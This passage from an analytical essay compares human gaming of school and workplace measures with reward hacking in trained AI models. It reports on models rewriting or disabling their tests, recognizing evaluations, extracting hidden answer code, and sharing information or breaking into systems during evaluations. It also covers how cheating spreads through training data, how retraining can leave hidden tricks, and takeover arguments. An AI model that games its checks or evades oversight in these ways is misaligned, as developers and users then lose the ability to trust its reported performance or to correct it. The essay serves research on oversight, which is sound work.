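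Exam boards and insurance promoters both gained from each new user. Because each method had sellers, their presence can't explain why the ECDL spread faster than the shelter, though it may explain why all three methods spread widely. The three cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each feature contributed.

By 2017 the press had been writing about the ECDL for about two years, yet many schools still entered few pupils or none. One school leader who received PiXL's message objected that it went against the government's warnings about gaming. Another head teacher, Liam Collins, thought fear of losing their jobs would drive some heads' choice of courses. The curve therefore reflects how many heads were willing to use the method as well as how many had heard of it.

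Another reason not to expect every known method to spread like these is that researchers and journalists study methods that have become common enough to notice. A shelter that only two companies tried would probably never appear in a study. Wolf's figures are unusual in including some methods that never caught on. In 2009/10, pupils earned 462,182 level 2 vocational awards but only 1,284 free-standing mathematics awards at the same level. Only about 3,000 pupils completed the Diploma at that level, even though the government had designed it and it counted in the tables.

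## Experiments and incident reports on trained AI models

School records show when a course became popular, but not what each head teacher knew or had already tried. Researchers can keep every attempt an AI model makes during training and test copies of it saved at different stages.

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on feedback. The model produces several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scores can come from people who rate the answers, or from a *reward model* trained to predict those ratings. For mathematics and programming, they can also come from an automatic check, such as tests that the model's program has to pass. In *reward hacking*, a model in training games its evaluator by getting a high score in a way its designers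 didn't intend. A model can learn to get high scores from the reward model or human raters instead of doing the task, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). For example, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes language models whose text scored very highly with a reward model but badly with people.

Most experiments on how gaming develops use automatic checks, because these let researchers tell fairly reliably when a model cheated. The experiments are weaker evidence about how models game human raters. Researchers also usually leave a loophole on purpose, so their figures show what a model can learn, not how often gaming happens in a company's own training or when people use the finished model.

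### Sudden changes between models and during training

Some early evidence of sudden change comes from simulated agents rather than language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained networks of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. In a traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic, while larger ones stopped them from merging at all. Suppose 20 cars slow from 55 to 50 miles an hour to let one more in, so that all 21 average 50. If that car is kept from moving instead, the other 20 stay at 55 and the average is 52.4, so the reward is higher even though one commute never ends.

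With five of the nine rewards, larger networks performed worse on the true goal, and in four of those five the change was abrupt. But each network was trained separately, so these results don't show that any network changed suddenly during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the typical curve for a sudden change during training, in which the score and the true performance rise together until the true performance collapses and the score keeps rising.

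Later research on language models doesn't point to a single level of ability at which gaming takes over. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, nearly all models did well on the tests they could see, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Stronger models could more often write a program that worked, so they had less need to fit it to the visible tests.

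In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) also found that the difficulty of honest work affected when gaming began. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs, without suggesting that they do so. For about the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but usually included checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but now the tests printed a message and checked nothing, and gaming soon dominated. The same pattern occurred in all five repetitions with each model.

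Both models had been rewriting the tests from the first step, so the takeover didn't begin when they discovered that they could. It depended partly on how rarely honest work earned a reward. Given easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never went back to gaming. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers counted towards training, gaming returned sooner under lower limits.

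Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how the timing varied across a larger set of 325 runs with small models, recording the first step at which at least half of the answers gamed the tests. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem, the learning rate and chance. The model's rate of gaming before training did not determine it. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical timing of five others with identical settings, they were off by 24 percent on average. Using a simulator to help choose the order of the problems roughly doubled the time before gaming reached the halfway mark.

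More attempts per problem could make gaming start earlier in training, because training can reinforce a trick only when it appears. If a trick appears in one attempt in a thousand, a set of 16 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing it, and a set of 64 has a 6 percent chance. Once the trick appears in one attempt in ten, a set of 16 has an 81 percent chance. Gaming can therefore stay rare for a long time and then grow fast, much like the copying curve in the earlier table, even if the model's abilities improve smoothly.

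There is less evidence from companies' own training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that models have tampered with tests in real training environments. Deng and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper as one of several studies in which training quickly made a rare trick common. Wu and Tang cite it, among other papers, for the claim that gaming a score can develop into wider misbehavior, including deception.

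OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout the part of o3's training they studied. They also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's paper on the model and found no misbehavior. Because the model had rarely gamed its training, this result is only weak evidence about what gaming leads to.

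### Growing recognition of tests

Over the same part of its training, o3 increasingly recognized when its alignment was being tested, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, reported in September 2025. Alignment tests use constructed situations to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One, for example, gave o3 a chance to falsify a log. The share of answers in which o3's written reasoning identified such a test as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training had not included tests of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 wasn't simply calling everything an alignment test.

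Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored from outside. In the log test, metagaming grew steadily while the total length of the reasoning hardly changed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published transcripts support the OpenAI researchers' interpretation.

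Remarks about being tested can also come from the training text. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, traced these remarks in an open model whose developers had released copies from every stage of training. When OLMo had only learned to predict text, about 1.2 percent of its reasoning on safety questions contained them. They became common after the developers trained it on answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of safety questions, 21 percent of those answers contained such remarks. The next stage used answers with fewer remarks, and OLMo's rate dropped sharply. It then rose unevenly by about half during reinforcement learning, when the model's own answers are scored.

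The first of these increases looks like imitation, since OLMo learned from text that another model had written. The last is more likely to come from familiarity with an evaluator, but the developers didn't release the answers that OLMo produced during that stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check what training had rewarded.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They measured how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent. Within each of the three companies that had several models in the study, the newest model scored highest. The benchmark measures how well models can recognize tests when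 asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

It is less clear how models' recognition of evaluations depends on their size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a regular increase with model size, but *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern differed between model families.

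Companies have reported increases in their own models' spoken recognition of being tested. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic saw it rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time, so the rate depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic reported significantly more spoken recognition in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*. An outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

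### Recognizing a test without gaming it

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. To game the test, it also has to work out what the evaluator rewards and change its behavior to match, and it can get this wrong. In *SayDo* (2026), a test with simulated robots, one model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested and that the right response might be to refuse a dangerous instruction to pour a liquid. It then concluded that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

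A model can also game an evaluation without recognizing that it is being evaluated. For example, if it writes the answers to the visible tests into a program, the program will pass them either way. Wu and Tang found that gaming in their two models tracked an internal signal for taking shortcuts much more closely than one for being evaluated.

Researchers can easily overestimate how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, because obvious tests often contain obviously harmful requests. Suppose a model receives 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 subtly harmful ones. It refuses 90 percent of the blatant requests and 50 percent of the subtle ones. It mentions that it may be in a test in 40 percent of the blatant cases and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Even if these remarks don't affect whether it refuses, it will refuse 82 percent of the requests where it mentions a test and 66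 percent of the others.

A study by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found gaps of 3 to 18 percentage points, according to Bharadwaj and Kirk. To remove the distortion, the researchers compared answers to the same question with and without such a remark. The effect on refusals varied widely over OLMo's training. Reinforcement learning seemed to increase it, but the results were too noisy to show a clear trend.

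Experiments that add or remove a model's remarks about being tested have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes one study in which this changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others, but suspicion didn't appear to influence outcomes systematically. Anthropic likewise describes the effects of suspicion on Claude Sonnet 5's behavior as modest so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, which found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

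In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the end of the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and o3's release. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In deployment, OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01 percent of a sample of its employees' coding conversations and 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT responses. These figures also count only written reasoning, so they would miss any recognition of testing that the model didn't write down.

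### How often models game, and how methods spread

Gaming can make a test almost useless as a measure of ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

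| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats answers the model got by cheating as evidence of skill. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

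Newer models can game less than older ones. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. The problems were designed to have no honest solution, so the rates for ordinary work are probably much lower. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal. In one of the two studies it reviews, models trained on increasingly gameable tasks later tampered with their own reward, but in less than 1 percent of cases.

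The problem may be growing in companies' own training. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post reporting that loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. METR also warns that if future models misbehave much less often in its tests, the reason may be that they have learned to avoid detection.

A method of gaming can also pass from one model to another through training data. Khalifa and colleagues built an arithmetic puzzle that a model could either solve or game by tampering with the files that defined the puzzle and checked the answer. Of eight models trained directly on the puzzle, two learned to game it. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every example that passed the check, as developers commonly do, so the training data included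 about 190 examples of cheating.

After this, several models went from almost no gaming to frequent gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually gamed 96 percent of the puzzles. Others hardly changed, including one about as large as the models that gamed most. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, it took longer before gaming rose sharply when 5 percent of the examples showed cheating than when 10 or 20 percent did.

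The examples seem to have passed on a specific method as well as a tendency to cheat. The model that reached 96 percent almost always disabled the check. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Finished models can also share information. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared information during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the finding.

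## Arguments for and against applying the human record to trained models

Experiments on small models can't settle what will happen when developers train much more capable ones on human judgement, so the question is still largely a matter of argument. The threshold argument predicts that such training will work for a while and then fail. It has three premises:

1. While a model can't tell the evaluator's verdict from the truth, feedback teaches it what its developers intended.
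2. Once it can, it gets the best score by satisfying the evaluator wherever the evaluator is wrong.
3. As models become more capable, every one of them reaches that point.

### Who makes the argument

No well-known work puts the argument in exactly this form, but several make parts of it. In the 2021 ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a model that predicts what a security camera will record. The model's internal calculations may show that a thief will tamper with the camera, even though the picture will look normal. Developers train the model to answer questions such as whether a diamond is safe, using cases simple enough for people to judge.

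*ELK Proposal*, a forum post on the problem, explains that a model that reports what it has worked out would score as well in this training as one that reports what it predicts a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a summary for general readers, concludes that a model would have "no reason to prefer either" approach. This argument is weaker than the threshold argument because it makes the outcome unpredictable but doesn't imply that every capable model will fail.

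In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result about *evaluation simulators*, models that give whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, then any model that always finds the highest-scoring answer is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, because an honest model would score no higher.

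One of their examples is a model that judges whether programs are correct and learns from a human engineer's labels. Suppose she labels 1,000 programs. Forty contain a subtle timing bug, and she wrongly passes 24 of them, but she judges the other 960 correctly. A model that always gives the true answer agrees with her on 976 programs. A model that has learned that she usually misses timing bugs can call all 40 programs correct and agree with her on 984. If it can also predict which 24 she will miss, it can agree with her on all 1,000.

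A false answer scores higher than the truth only where the engineer is more likely to be wrong than right. If she had missed only 16 of the 40 bugs, telling the truth would have scored 984 and calling every program correct would have scored 976. But this threshold applies separately to each kind of program, so if she has twenty blind spots and the model learns about them at different times, its answers get worse in twenty small steps. To fail all at once, it would have to learn something more general, such as how she checks code.

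Feedback given as marks may not produce even small jumps. If people give confident answers a slightly higher mark on average, a model gains from the start by sounding a little more confident. Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't settle the timing, because they describe models that already choose the best-scoring answer in every situation.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) comes closest to claiming that every model eventually learns to game its evaluators. She considers a powerful model that developers train on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. If companies race to train ever more powerful models this way, she thinks the likely result is eventually an AI takeover. Her forecast is about the outcome, and gaming could grow gradually or suddenly before then.

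*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* questions whether predicting what people think is generally easier to learn than finding the right answer. It argues that a model that predicts people must still learn to reason as they do, which is no simpler than reasoning correctly. It also argues that a model is more likely to predict people if the training data reflects more of their biases. If so, the more carefully people label the data, the lower the risk. But the post says that in cases like the camera, a model that reports what it knows may be much more complex than one that simulates a viewer.

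### What the human record can test

Human evidence is most useful for judging whether insiders who can predict an evaluator will exploit that ability. Many people did, but the auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly at plants that couldn't replace them, even though they knew just as well how to cheat there.

The human record also casts doubt on the idea that feedback works properly until the learner can predict the evaluator. American teachers could inflate scores by dropping a few topics that never came up on the exam, long before anyone could have predicted a whole exam. If models are similar, feedback will start to go wrong earlier than the threshold argument implies, but in smaller steps. In the engineer's case, a single blind spot is enough to make some of the model's answers worse.

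Human organizations offer almost no evidence on whether growing ability brings every learner to this point. Teachers and factory managers gain experience over their careers, but they don't become many times more capable than the people who evaluate them.

### Where models resemble insiders

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the rat population by paying for dead rats, and later for just their tails. Some residents responded by breeding rats. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that the same process, which they call proxy failure, occurs in organizations, brains and machines. Proxy failure requires feedback based on an imperfect measure and some way to raise the measure without serving the goal.

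Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Addictive drugs, for example, raise the brain's dopamine signal, one of its stand-ins for value, so the brain comes to overvalue the drug. If John and colleagues are right, a model can game its evaluator without understanding it, so the lack of anything like a scheming teacher is not a reason to reject the comparison with people.

They claim only that there is pressure toward failure. They don't claim that every measure fails, or say how fast failure happens. They expect less of it where the evaluator also faces competition. For example, a developer whose model wrote useless programs would lose customers, although they can punish only the gaming they notice.

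When an evaluator stays the same, both people and models have time to find its errors. New York's mathematics tests repeatedly covered the same part of the syllabus, and a reward model's errors remain until developers retrain or replace it.

Both people and models also find it easier to game a predictable evaluator. Inspections in Chile reduced hake sales less when inspectors kept to a timetable. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues' stronger theorem applies only to mistakes with a pattern. If the engineer's 24 mistakes were random lapses, a model couldn't find any group of programs on which she was usually wrong, so answering truthfully would still be its best strategy. This is an argument for varying who checks a model's work, since two engineers are less likely than one to be consistently wrong about the same kind of program.

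Replacing the evaluator should set gaming back, as new exams do, but only if what the learner knows is specific to the old evaluator. A teacher who has drilled the words on an old vocabulary test has to start again with a new list, but a model that has learned that people reward confident answers can use this on the next group. Humans also reuse some of what they learn. After the government removed the ECDL from the league tables, some schools found another IT course within a year.

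Finally, both people and models reuse methods that others have found. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, about 190 examples of cheating were enough to pass a method from one model to others. According to Cotra, METR and Redwood Research investigated agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation and found that they had developed a "universal cheat".

### Whether more capable agents are more dangerous

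Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent whose work she can't fully observe. Researchers increasingly apply this theory to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the law of agency to analyze AI agents that carry out tasks online with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI researchers have coined terms such as "deferred subversion" for behavior that economists had already defined. A shared vocabulary is useful, but it isn't evidence that economists' findings hold for AI.

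The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, thinks that the human record does apply to trained models, and that it is reassuring. He was responding to Christiano, who had predicted that machine learning would become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police. People would gradually lose the ability to get what they really wanted, perhaps without any clear moment of failure. Later, systems that had learned to seek influence might suddenly take control.

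Hanson replies that agents usually gain only modestly from what their principals can't see. Economists call this gain an *agency rent*. Suppose a job is worth $200 to an employer and would cost a worker $100 in effort. If the employer can't see whether he is working, she may have to pay him $120 so that he has something to lose if she catches him shirking. The extra $20 is his rent. Hanson thinks these rents generally grow in proportion to the work. On a job twice the size, the worker's rent would be $40, but the employer's gain would also double, from $80 to $160.

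He points out that economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find limited losses. He also suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be better off with more capable ones. In his view, anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to explain why.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that economists have mostly studied different situations. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that results depend heavily on the details of each model. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so the evaluator has none of the blind spots that the threshold argument relies on.

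A few models include a principal who is unaware of some of the agent's options. But economists told Carlier and Davidson that one learns little from these models because their conclusions follow so directly from their assumptions. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model, but a useful one. He added that unawareness must be common in real agency relations, so economists would have noticed if it caused many problems that their models couldn't explain.

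The human record supports Hanson on how common unawareness is. The Department of Labor did not expect dropping its cost measure to offset the benefits of its new measures, and the researchers in Chile did not foresee the trick with the ice. The damage was limited in both cases, but an inspector could understand the ice trick as soon as somebody explained it. A model far more capable than its evaluators might game them in ways they couldn't recognize even when shown. The cases from schools and markets can't show how much harm that would do.

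Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, objects instead that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can stop them. Carlier and Davidson find it plausible that institutions or rivals can do this while AI systems are about as smart as people. They add that people would quickly stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to a contract. That prediction seems optimistic if the systems are good at satisfying whoever checks their work.

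A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested testing Hanson's example by comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers. Equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in ability doesn't make agents more dangerous, but the gap between a child and an adult may be much smaller than the one between people and future models.

Carlier and Davidson also report a broader historical argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on a growing number of imperfect measures and pursued them harder. This is a good reason to doubt that relying on measures inevitably makes people worse off. However, evaluators repaired or dropped many of the measures that failed, as England did with its vocational awards and the United States did with its job training standards. The improvement may therefore depend on people's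 ability to notice that a measure has failed.

Carlier and Davidson note that copying a model is much easier than training another worker, so AI agents may face stiffer competition, which might reduce agency rents. But Hanson's own list of things that make agency problems worse includes easy coordination among agents, and identical copies of a model may be very good at coordinating.

### Conscience, reputation and fear

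Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward in AI training to an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, and they think the same is true of rewards. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her way. She walks around it, because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock the vase over.

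This suggests that models will exploit gaps that many people would leave alone. One English school leader objected to the ECDL on principle, and fear of blame seems to have kept officials in Kirov from forging many receipts. Training reinforces whatever scored well, with no separate penalty for dishonesty unless the developers add one. Scruples can also delay people from using a method they have already learned. If models have no such scruples, predictions based on the human record will overestimate this delay.

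But human motives also cause gaming. New York's teachers raised marks mostly to help pupils they knew, and loyalty to Larionov seems to have helped the fraud in Ryazan. A model that marked exams would not know the pupils, so it would not necessarily be the less honest marker.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note another difference that favors models. A worker has her own goals, so her employer has to give her a reason to pursue his. Developers choose a model's goal, so in principle there is no conflict. In practice they can only give it a reward, which never exactly matches what they want, so a conflict can still arise.

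The robot with the boxes had also learned nothing about vases, whereas language models learn from human text, which contains a great deal about breakages, cheating and what people think of both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could consult human norms when its instructions didn't cover a situation, and today's models do so to some extent. Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat nearly halved its gaming of impossible problems. But training can weaken this restraint, as it did in Wu and Tang's models when honest work rarely earned a reward.

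Employers can also choose not to reward a measure. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in a 1991 model that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them a bonus for test scores, because a bonus draws effort away from things that tests miss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI, suggesting that developers of a self-driving car might reward speed less than they could because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score. This advice probably works better for teachers, who may care about their pupils without a bonus, than for a car, which would still need something else to make it courteous.

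### Copies and repeated attempts

Use of the ECDL took about three years to peak because each school or trust had to hear about it and decide whether to use it. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same in every copy. If training teaches the model a way to game its evaluators, every customer's copy can use it from the day of release. From the outside, this would look more sudden than almost anything in the human record, even if the model had learned the method gradually. The closest human case is Volkswagen's software, which was also copied into many cars.

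Copies of one model have identical weights, so human adoption curves are a poor guide to how gaming spreads among them. The curves may be more relevant to how gaming spreads between companies, whose models can learn from each other's answers. Identical weights also make gaming faster to fix, because a developer can update every copy it hosts, whereas a school inspector has to persuade schools one at a time.

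Models also get far more practice than people. A teacher who sees one exam paper a year sees thirty in thirty years. If a training run has 1,000 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, the model receives about a million scores. Pupils' results usually take two to four years to recover after a change of exam, but that is a poor guide to how long a model would need.

Counting evaluations instead of years doesn't solve the problem, because people and models learn differently from each evaluation. A teacher can notice a gap in three past exam papers and plan a year of lessons around it. A model may need thousands of attempts before it happens to try a trick. Training can then make the trick common within a hundred steps. The long wait makes sudden growth in gaming more likely in models than in teachers who study past papers, even if both start with the same knowledge.

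### Testing, retraining and withdrawal

Developers have much more control over a model than employers have over their staff. They can test it on thousands of invented situations, change its training and test it again, or withdraw it. Gaming should therefore be easier to stop in a model than in any human organization. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such revisions to contracts that both sides expect to renegotiate once they know more.

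Cotra doubts that this would be enough. In the *Appendices* to her report, she still expects an eventual takeover if developers look for unwanted behavior and retrain the model to remove it. One reason for concern is that retraining can leave behind mostly the tricks that are hardest to detect. Suppose a model has learned 100 tricks, of which 90 are easy to spot and 10 are well hidden. Tests catch 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hidden ones, and retraining removes every trick that the tests catch. After one round, nine easy and nine hidden tricks remain. After a second round, about nine tricks remain, eight of them hidden.

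Actual gaming has fallen by more than 90 percent in this example, but the tests now detect hardly any of what remains, so the developers may think they have solved the problem. It would be worse if retraining also taught the model to hide its tricks. An independent test that caught hidden tricks more often would have the opposite effect, much as NAEP exposed score gains that the state's own test couldn't distinguish from learning.

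Developers may also be able to look inside a model, which employers cannot do with their staff. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reports that standard methods for spotting unusual activity can detect when a model isn't tracking the truth, even without labeled examples. Looking inside the model might also avoid the problem Friedl and colleagues found, since their result covers only training that depends on a model's behavior. But the researchers tested models they had made unreliable on purpose, and if a developer trains a model to pass such a check, the check becomes another evaluator to game.

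Developers who have these tools won't necessarily use them. Soviet regional leaders could have exposed false reports, but the reports made them look successful. A company that advertises its model's scores has a similar reason not to check them closely, which is an argument for letting outsiders run some of the tests.

Developers can also go back to a copy of the model from before it began gaming. This has no human equivalent, since a school can't make a teacher forget the past papers she has seen. But if developers train the old copy with the same evaluator, it may well learn to game again.
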